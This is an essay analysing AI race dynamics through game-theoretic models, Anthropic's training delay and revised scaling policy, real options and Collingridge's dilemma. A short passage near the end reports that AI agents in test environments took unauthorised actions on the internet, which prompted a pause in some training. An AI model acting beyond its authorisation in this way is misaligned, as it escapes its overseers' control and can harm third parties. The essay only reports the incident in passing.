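In these models, a company that holds back can lose the prize, but its rival's failure doesn't hurt it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a catastrophe that harms everyone. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and Tan revised it in May 2026. Two players, such as the US and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a sunk cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their payoffs are

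- Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

In Tan's model π rises with the time spent on safety research, but at any given moment it is the same for both players. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, therefore cancels when a player compares leading with following:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], a threshold that doesn't depend on D. But leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ [(1 − S)π], which is higher than the first threshold if the follower's share is small. In the range between the two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other deploy.

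Suppose I is 10, π is 80%, S is 0 and D is 100. If the prize is 25, the leader's expected value is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10, and the follower's is −20. Each player deploys because it expects to lose 10 by leading instead of 20 by following, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. The next table shows how large the prize must be for each condition to hold.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | A player prefers leading to following | Leading has positive value for the leader | Deployment has positive value for both players together |
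|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

The region widens as D increases because the threshold for a worthwhile deployment rises while the threshold for racing stays the same. (Tan's third proposition subtracts the two in the wrong order, but its conclusion is right.) So in the basic model, a worse catastrophe means that more of the players' deployments aren't worthwhile, but it doesn't make players deploy earlier.

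The last column counts the catastrophe twice, once for each player. If the players are companies rather than countries, even this count leaves out most of the people who would suffer.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability only partly does, because a player wins the prize only if the system is safe. If π falls from 80% to 50%, the prize needed to make racing worthwhile rises from 12.5 to 20. This qualifies Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, would do little to slow the race. Tan assumes that a warning shot would raise players' estimates of D. If it also convinced them that their systems were less likely to be safe, it could stop a race for a prize of 15.

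### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan derives two ways to stop players from deploying too early. One is a liability that only the leader pays if its system causes a catastrophe. It doesn't cancel out, because the follower doesn't pay it. If the follower's share is zero, a liability of at least 2D makes the leader wait until deployment benefits the two players together. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 62.5, and even a liability of 50 raises it to 25.

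Because nobody could collect damages after human extinction, Tan proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In Tan's equation, by contrast, the leader pays only with probability 1 − π. If an uncertified leader is certain to lose its deposit, the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, or 40 in the example, which makes the idea more practical, provided the certificate is reliable. Tan acknowledges that 2D would exceed anyone's means if D were the cost of global ruin, and considers liability most useful for severe disasters that people would survive. The scheme would also require someone with the power to collect a deposit from a superpower.

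The other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize. Tan's formula for the smallest sufficient share is

S* = (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D].

In the example it is 40%, and if D is 1,000 it is nearly 49%. With an equal split, neither player gains by leading. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share the profits of AGI. But the winner would have to honour this commitment after gaining what Tan assumes is complete dominance. Prize-sharing would be easiest to enforce if the winner still depended on other countries, but then the prize would be less one-sided.

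### When Tan's assumptions fail

In Tan's model, the players split a fixed prize, so any gain for the follower is a loss for the leader. But AGI could benefit both, for example by curing diseases. Suppose the follower gets benefits worth half of V without reducing the leader's. In the example with a D of 100, the threshold for racing rises to 25, so players still race for prizes between 25 and 37.5, where leading has a negative value. This suicide region disappears if the follower's benefits exceed two thirds of V. If they are worth 90% of V, each player would rather let the other go first unless the prize is above 125.

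A follower could also suffer a loss. Tan describes the second country as losing its sovereignty, but the equations set its prize at zero. If being dominated by a successful leader meant a loss of 10 for the follower, the threshold for racing would fall from 12.5 to 2.5. Governments that fear domination may therefore race for an AGI they don't expect to profit from.

AI companies that trail the leaders don't seem to be in this position yet. As the comparison of open-weight models showed, they often catch up within months, which is evidence against winner-takes-all competition among current systems. It is weaker evidence about a system that could speed up its own development, since the leader might then pull further ahead.

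The most fragile assumption is that both players' systems are equally risky. Tan considers a player who believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. If the player puts the chance of safety at 80% for its own system and 75% for its rival's, it thinks going first would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.05 × D, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With a D of 100, this premium lowers the threshold for racing to 6.25, and with a D of 200 the player will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. A worse catastrophe therefore does speed up the race when a player believes its own system is safer. Both players can believe this, though at most one of them is right.

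The effect reverses if the rival's system would be safer, perhaps only because it would come later. Suppose the rival would deploy in a year if it faced no competition, and another year of research would raise the chance of safety from 80% to 84%. The threshold for deploying now is then 17.5 if D is 100 and 62.5 if D is 1,000. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if the rival's system would be exactly as dangerous.

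Tan's comparison also leaves out what happens if both players hold back. In a nuclear standoff, as Tan points out, a country that doesn't strike first can survive, so the harm from war counts in full against striking. An AGI race would be similar if each player could rely on the other to wait. With a prize of 25 and a D of 100, waiting would then be worth 0 to each player and leading would be worth −10, so neither would deploy.

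That trust would have to last. If the prize is likely to grow beyond 37.5, the point above which leading has a positive value, each player may expect the other to deploy then and try to deploy first. The same backward reasoning that brought the two investors down from 200 to 100 could then make the race start earlier. Restraint is stable only if holding back together stays more valuable than leading. A worse catastrophe makes restraint more stable in this case, because it lowers the value of leading but not the value of holding back together.

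### When restraint can be stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, gives both countries the choice to hold back. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first, while a country at the baseline pace has only a probability x of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect dangers such as losing control of the system.

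A country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c whatever the first country does. So c drops out of the first country's comparison, as it does for Tan, and accelerating is better. Mutual acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium, even when mutual restraint is one too.

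If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, the left-hand side is 24. These are one country's payoffs for two values of c.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

With a cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. With a cost of 40, a country does best to copy its rival, so it should hold back if it thinks the chance that the rival will accelerate is below 40%. With a cost of 240, that threshold would rise to 90%.

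In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this situation a "trust dilemma". They argue that the usual reasons for an American race to superintelligence also show why a race would be dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might start a war to prevent it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adding risks that accumulate over time may likewise create conditions for cooperation.

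Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, but that the race is already under way. This is a fair point when a rival is about to deploy. But each generation of models needs another training run, so AI developers keep making new decisions, and a country that accelerated last year can still slow down this year.

Abraham and colleagues also model repeated decisions. Two countries might agree to keep to the baseline pace and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, the agreement can hold even if c is small, as long as the countries earn more from AI in the meantime by both keeping to the baseline pace than by racing. Once AGI is likely in the next round, those earnings matter less, and so does the threat of future punishment. Cooperation is therefore easiest to sustain before the final stage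 of a race, where Tan's model applies best.

The RAND model optimistically assumes that both countries agree on how dangerous acceleration is. If one government puts this danger, c, at 40 and the other puts it at 10, the second will accelerate, and the first should then do the same. The model also assigns no shared catastrophic cost to the baseline pace, which still ends in AGI, so the result supports a slower race more directly than a halt.

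### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he says Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

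The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low, but notes that Anthropic didn't stop its research during the delay.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company can give up six weeks of a lead of a few months while delaying dangerous capabilities worldwide by only a few days. The estimate also doesn't capture everything the delay might achieve. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights harder to steal, it could prevent an irreversible leak even if rivals don't slow down.

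Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones, and Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland predicts that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and 60- to 90-day waits by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

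A company's delay may be worth more if others copy it. In the release example, waiting is worth 24 when h is 60%, which is less than the 26 from releasing now. If the company's restraint persuades its rival to be more careful and h falls to 40%, waiting is worth 28. Amodei describes such a mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people choose to work at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

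Tan cites Amodei as someone who races because he thinks his rivals are less careful. Amodei rejects this description and says that Anthropic's strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he also writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The last claim is close to a saviour premium.

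### One company's option and society's

By waiting, Anthropic can preserve its option to train its next model later, under better conditions. But as soon as any capable developer goes ahead, society loses its option to decide later whether anyone should have a system of that kind.

A rival's release becomes harder to prevent as the number of developers grows. Suppose five rivals could release the system in the example, each with an independent 20% chance of doing so during the wait. Each rival will probably wait, but the chance that at least one will release it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so the company should release now. The combined risk would fall below one half only if each rival's chance were below about 13%.

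The company's calculation also differs from society's. If the rival releases, the 10 that the company loses goes to the rival. Counting that gain, waiting is worth 36 − 10h to society, which is more than 26 for every h below 1. When h is between one half and 1, the company therefore gains by releasing even though society would do better if it waited, and a company that says it has to act because somebody else will may be right only about its own interests.

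In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in its training in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

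An agreement can change the countries' payoffs as well as their expectations of each other. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating alone. A penalty above 14 for accelerating would make mutual restraint stable, and one above 24 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that accelerates. If the shared cost is 40, mutual restraint is stable without a penalty, but the countries still need enough reason to trust each other.

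Verification can provide that reason, and it also reduces the loss from misplaced trust. Suppose monitoring gave the company an 80% chance of learning about a rival's release early enough to release too and still earn its 10. Waiting would then be better than releasing now whenever h was below about 83%, instead of 50%. Monitoring would therefore make waiting the better choice for more companies, though it wouldn't protect the public from the rival's system.

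Anthropic has said a pause would require the leading companies to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other.

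People disagree about how much can be done without such an agreement. Amodei wants coordination with China on safety, but considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. The leading country could perhaps take one extra year for safety work on its own, but if ten years were needed, its rivals would overtake it long before the work was finished.

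Verification has a drawback near the end of a race. As long as inspectors can show that a rival is years away from AGI, the leading country can spend more time on safety without being overtaken. But if they show that the leader is about to deploy, the country behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so a country that learns it is losing still has a reason to wait.

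## Will anyone use an option that has been kept open?

Even a company with no rivals gains by waiting only if somebody acts on what it learns. In the release example, holding back is worth 36 because the company is certain to cancel the release if the news is bad. Quasi-option value (QOV) therefore assumes that whoever decides next period will see the information, be able to act on it and choose well.

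Let q now be the probability that the company acts on bad news. Otherwise it releases the system anyway and loses 50. Holding back is then worth

0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 50 = 16 + 20q.

QOV falls from 20 to 20q, and waiting beats the 26 from releasing now only when q is above one half.

Small failures can together remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time and the board misreads one result in ten. The company then makes the right choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and waiting is worth 25.9, slightly less than releasing now. With only one of these faults, waiting would be worth 30.4.

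A greater danger makes waiting more attractive even when q is low, but only up to a point, because a company can also decide now never to release.

| Bad outcome | Value of releasing now | Best choice without waiting | Waiting is best if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 26 | Release now | 50% |
| −100 | 6 | Release now | 25% |
| −150 | −14 | Never release | 40% |
| −500 | −154 | Never release | 82% |

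In the last row, a company that would ignore bad news one time in four should give up the project permanently instead of postponing it. But it must be able to make that decision binding, for example by deleting the model, because later managers who might ignore bad news may also ignore an old decision.

### When is a series of decisions an option?

*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that a staged plan's flexibility comes from being able to stop, not from paying in instalments. Managers often call a plan flexible because it has stages, but a series of investments is a real option only if the company has criteria for abandoning it and someone who will apply them.

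A share option meets this condition easily. Its owner can't affect the share's value, can look up the price at any time, and loses the option on a fixed date. A project to develop a new technology usually has no market price or expiry date, and the company's own work changes the project's value. Adner and Levinthal add that a company can show that a product succeeds in one market, but can't show that it would fail in every market or that another year's work wouldn't fix it.

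Managers' career concerns make it even harder to stop a project. An executive with twenty projects can treat each one as an option, but Adner and Levinthal describe the manager of a single project as "being the option", and that manager may suffer if the company cancels it. Staff at one high-technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving.

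Their remedy is to set a project's scope, deadlines and stopping criteria at the start. However, these limits could end a project that has failed at its original purpose but discovered something better. They therefore think real options suit a foreign factory or a technology licence better than open-ended research.

This weakens the case for learning about AI by using it, since the people who run a trial often have a stake in continuing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* assumes that a company can abandon a pilot, so the most it can lose in the model is the pilot's initial cost. A hospital department that has reorganised its work around a pilot may find it harder to abandon.

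Three other management scholars, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, replied in the same journal issue with *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. They objected that companies can also change a project's scale or purpose, and that strict criteria reflect only what executives knew at the start. Organisations have other ways to end failing projects, such as appointing new managers, announcing a spending limit, or separating the people who start projects from those who evaluate them. McGrath had advised a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. The team switched to small initial markets, which made it easier for the company to change course, and the company later closed the venture.

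In *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), Zardkoohi argued that people persist with failing projects mainly outside unregulated for-profit firms. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal replied that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a simple implementation problem.

McGrath and colleagues' reply is persuasive for most business projects. For example, a hospital that is disappointed with an AI scan reader can use it for something else. Their reply is weaker for publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't redirect the release afterwards. The developer can refuse only before the release, so it matters a great deal whether anyone is prepared to refuse then.

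Continuing a project after bad news can make sense for a company. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" once costs are sunk. Suppose a developer plans to spend 100 on a model and learns, after spending 70, that the model will be worth only 50. It would not have started had it known this, but finishing costs 30 and brings in 50, so it should finish. If the model would also do 40 of harm to other people, society would be better off if the developer stopped. The more a developer has already spent, the stronger its private reason to continue despite such news.

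### Collingridge's dilemma

So far the cost of acting on bad news has stayed the same while the company waits. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that this cost usually rises. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they couldn't have predicted the effects on air quality or social life. Now the effects are plain, but cities, jobs and other technologies depend on cars.

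Collingridge called this dependence "entrenchment." It can happen without any single irreversible decision, because each new user makes the technology a little harder to change.

He doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should be quick and cheap to find and fix, and should do little damage in the meantime. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he found in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A large AI data centre shows most of these signs, although its owner can quite easily replace the model it runs.

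Leaded petrol is a useful test of the dilemma. After workers died making the lead additive in the 1920s, its makers insisted that it was dangerous only in concentrated form. Kovarik's *ETHYL* recounts that public health scientists, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale, called for safer alternatives. The US Public Health Service appointed a committee, which did not investigate the alternatives despite reports that they were already in wide use. Investigators did find signs of lead exposure among garage workers. Sutton writes in *Chemistry World* that a British official report was still reassuring about lead in petrol in 1980, and that leaded petrol lasted about 100 years and the campaign against it almost as long.

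The dilemma explains only part of this history. The full harm was unknown in the 1920s, but the evidence already justified looking at other additives while the industry was young. Collingridge's work on experts helps to explain the rest. Genus and Stirling describe what he called the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When a few experts dominate a field, new information may never reach the people who could act on it.

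Croy's main criticism is that Collingridge's advice requires the foresight Collingridge says people lack. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or tell which design would be cheapest to correct. Flexibility is also expensive, as Collingridge admitted, and the mistakes it protects against may turn out to be rare or trivial. People can't just keep as many options open as possible, because every decision closes some and opens others, so they need to predict which ones they will want.

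This is a strong objection to choosing the most correctable technology whatever its disadvantages. It is weaker where people can compare how hard the options are to reverse without knowing what will go wrong. A developer doesn't need to predict how people will misuse a model to know that it can switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights. Croy proposes that, while a technology is new, at least some of the versions under development should be easy to correct.

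Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in correcting it, but he didn't explain how to identify them or give them influence over more powerful groups. Someone may therefore know about a mistake and how to fix it, but have no authority to do so.

### Could American companies remove Chinese models?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of open-weight models from China. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) summarises their warning that if such models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

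The chairmen's foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report supports a less definite claim, because the years and billions it mentions refer to an earlier pattern that the chairmen believe is emerging again with AI. Their main example is telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about it in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. For AI models that companies have adapted and built into other products, the foreword says replacement "can take months of work".

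A company that knows which models it uses could more plausibly replace one in months than in years, since it can test another model, rewrite its instructions and repeat its safety checks. Replacing a model across the economy could take much longer, because companies can rename it, alter it and pass it on inside other products. The chairmen propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. In line with Collingridge's advice, this would make mistakes quicker to find and cheaper to correct, even if companies kept using the same models.

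The Huawei case is also evidence about q. The chairmen say the response came "far too late" despite an early warning. Congress and the carriers both had the information while the equipment was still relatively cheap to remove, but the carriers would have paid for the switch, and the national security benefit would have gone mostly to others. The chairmen want Congress to restrict Chinese models and build up American ones, so they have a reason to stress the danger of delay. Their account still shows that a government can keep an option open for years and use it only after it has become expensive.

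### Deciding in advance when to stop

An if-then commitment specifies in advance which action will follow a given finding. An AI company might promise to stop training if a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon and the company can't yet prevent misuse. This gives the company the stopping criteria that Adner and Levinthal ask for. If, without a commitment, the probability q that a company acts on bad news is only 40%, waiting is worth 24 and the company should release now. A commitment that raised q to 90% would make waiting worth 34.

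A rigid trigger might also block some safe releases, losing a gain of 60 each time. In this example, the commitment is still worth having as long as it wrongly blocks no more than about 22% of the good cases (8 ÷ 36). So occasional mistakes alone are not a sufficient reason to do without a trigger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known commitment of this kind. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures.

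The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But this was a trigger for adding protection, and Anthropic still released the model.

Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a third version in February. The company dropped its pledge to stop training at a set threshold unless it could be sure of safety, and adopted more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rivals do reduce the value of waiting, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge. A company that will keep a promise only if its competitors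 make a similar one should say so in the promise.

The policy had allowed for this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an advocate of the change points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and had said it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The advocate also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a comment on the post, a critic recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy was binding. People who relied on those assurances overestimated q.

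Flexible judgement has some merit, since thresholds written in 2023 reflected what people knew about AI then. Anthropic also says the new version makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. But Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company will now rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself, though he concedes that dropping a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently. The objection is serious because a company that has already paid for a model has a strong interest in finding that the model's benefits exceed its risks.

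AI companies do sometimes pause training. Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model without any such incident. These cases show that q isn't zero for a pause of a few weeks, but they provide little evidence that a threshold fixed in advance can make a company stop, or that a company would give up a finished model.

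A trigger is more credible if somebody outside the company can apply it. Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A requirement can bind an unwilling developer, but only if a regulator is willing to enforce it. A government that lacks the legal power or political will to act may do nothing when a company crosses a threshold.

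### Leaving the choice to future people

Arguments about humanity's long-term future often depend on a moral version of the same premise. Extinction would end every later choice, so it seems best to survive and let future people decide what to do. Leaving the decision to them is valuable only if they will be wiser or better informed than we are, or at least free to choose.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz apply the argument to the fear that humanity's future will contain more suffering than happiness. Extinction can't be undone, but if humanity survives, later generations can study the question and decide against settling space. For this option to have much value, later generations would have to know more than we do, care about others, hold values that we would accept on reflection, and be able to coordinate.

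Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that their own argument is limited because the option not to settle space is least likely to be used when it is most needed. People wise and unselfish enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it well if they went ahead. The worst futures are more likely to be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI system, that would not want to stop.

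In the release example, q should be the probability that people will act in the bad case, which can be far below the average across all cases. Suppose later people would be willing to abandon a harmful course in 60% of all futures, but in only 10% of the futures that turn out badly. An analyst who used the average would put QOV at 12, when it is only 2. An analyst could make the same error with AI companies, since a careless company is both more likely to build a dangerous system and less likely to heed a warning about it.

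Anthony DiGiovanni's *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"* (2021) disputes the overall conclusion, especially for people who think preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness. Others can accept that the option has little value and still want humanity to survive, because they expect the future to be good or think the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough to prevent extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give reasons other than option value for reducing extinction risk.

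Future people might be free to choose but no wiser than we are. QOV would then be zero, leaving only simple option value (SOV), the gain from still being able to act later. One might also think they have a right to make their own decisions, even bad ones. That is a reason to avoid closing off their choices, but it is a claim about fairness that no calculation of the value of information can establish.

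Today's decisions can also change what future people want. Adults whose childhood tutors were AI systems may see no reason to bring back human teachers. They may be right, since they will know the systems from experience, or they may never have learned what they are missing. Their approval would be better evidence if some schools had kept teaching without AI, so that people could compare the two.

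## Does irreversibility call for a fundamental decision or for smaller steps?

Someone who faces an irreversible step can wait, take a smaller step, or treat the choice as fundamental and examine it more widely before committing. Arrow and Fisher's result directly supports waiting, because a decision-maker who waits can still use information that arrives later. It supports smaller steps for the same reason, since a company that releases its system to a tenth of its users can still decide about the rest. But it doesn't directly support treating the choice as fundamental, because the planner in their model already knows every alternative and a search for more would be pointless.

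Anyone who argues for treating an irreversible decision as fundamental therefore has to show that irreversibility makes the search itself more valuable. They can start from the fact that analysis before a decision partly substitutes for correction afterwards.

### What is a wider survey worth?

Suppose that in the release example a thorough review could reveal at once whether the later effects will be +60 or −50. Without the review, the company releases the system and, if the news is bad, withdraws it at a cost of c, which leaves it with 10 − c. With the review, it would not release the system in the bad case and would get 0. The review is therefore worth 0.4 × (c − 10) when c is between 10 and 50.

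If c is below 10, the review is worth nothing, because the company would go ahead with the release whatever the review found. The review is worth 6 when c is 25, and 16 when c is 50 or more. So analyzing a decision in advance is worth most when nobody can correct it later.

This review covers only one plan, while a fundamental decision also involves looking for others. Suppose a survey of other plans has a 50% chance of finding one worth 40, such as giving vetted researchers access under contract. The table shows the value of the review and of the survey in three situations.

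| Company's situation | Best plan without either | Value of the review | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't withdraw, and will learn nothing by waiting | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Can't withdraw, but can wait and learn | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| Can withdraw at no cost | 46 | 0 | 0 |

Irreversibility makes both a wide survey and waiting more valuable, but waiting partly substitutes for the survey. In this example, the case for a wide survey is strongest where the case for waiting is weakest, because a company that will learn nothing more by waiting has only its own analysis to rely on. Bezos's rule combines the question of how thoroughly to examine a decision with the question of how quickly to make it, but a company can be both thorough and quick.

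A fundamental decision ends in an explicit commitment, which needs its own justification because option value is normally a reason not to bind oneself. The exception is a rule, such as an if-then commitment, that makes people more likely to act on bad news.

### Small steps rely on later correction

In the *Succession of Comparisons* section of his 1959 article, Lindblom gives four reasons why an administrator who moves in small steps avoids "serious lasting mistakes". Past steps have shown the likely results of similar ones. The administrator doesn't have to predict the results of a big jump. Each new step tests earlier predictions, and the administrator can often correct a mistake fairly quickly.

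Irreversibility removes the last of these advantages and weakens the others. A developer that publishes the weights of a small model learns something about how people might use a larger one, but it cannot withdraw the small one, whatever people do with it.

In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), David Braybrooke and Lindblom called this kind of policy remedial, meaning that officials move away from troubles they can see rather than towards an ideal. This approach suits a school whose pupils have started copying essays from a chatbot. It gives officials little guidance on a harm that nobody has experienced yet, and none if that harm would kill everyone.

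Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, objected in 1964 that small changes are enough only if present policies work tolerably well and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. With AI, the last two conditions often don't hold, since a school's experience with one year's models may be a poor guide to the next year's. The political philosopher Robert Goodin added that people may learn nothing from a small step if its effects appear only above some threshold or after a long delay.

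Etzioni responded that small decisions need a larger one to give them direction. An AI company's managers may vote every quarter on the budget for a new model without ever asking whether the company should build it. Together, these incremental votes carry out a fundamental decision. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of Lindblom's work, gives the theory only qualified support, partly because research on path dependence has challenged one of its assumptions. Path dependence means that early steps make some later ones much harder to take.

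These criticisms don't justify a return to the exhaustive analysis that Lindblom thought impossible. Jonathan Bendor concludes in *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing* that the case against such analysis has grown stronger since 1959. Lindblom's method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields. People making a fundamental decision can't study everything, so they should study most closely the consequences that nobody could correct later.

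### How the United States managed hazardous technologies

The best evidence for small steps comes from technologies that did less harm than people feared. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other civilian hazards had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse, who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, expected to find that the government had handled these hazards badly, but instead found "a surprisingly intelligent process".

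They accept that ordinary trial and error works well only if people can bear the errors and find out about them fairly soon. Where either condition fails, they advise decision-makers to change the situation so that it holds. If an error could be severe, regulators should first limit the damage it can do. If results will come too slowly, regulators can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it needed enriched uranium for the atomic bomb and didn't have time to test methods one by one.

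Their model case is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that altered bacteria would escape and start epidemics. Regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments, graded the rest by risk, and required stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. Scientists then deliberately tested some of the worst cases. As the results came in, regulators gradually relaxed the rules. By 1988 scientists had run thousands of experiments with no known health problems.

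This history supports taking small steps within a framework designed beforehand. The original rules rested on a broad look at what could go wrong, and the later changes were incremental. Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual adoption of AI has the same structure, because deciding which sectors must wait is a fundamental decision, after which each sector can adopt AI incrementally. The University of Utah's notes on Lindblom likewise advise officials to expand their future options and to build measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start.

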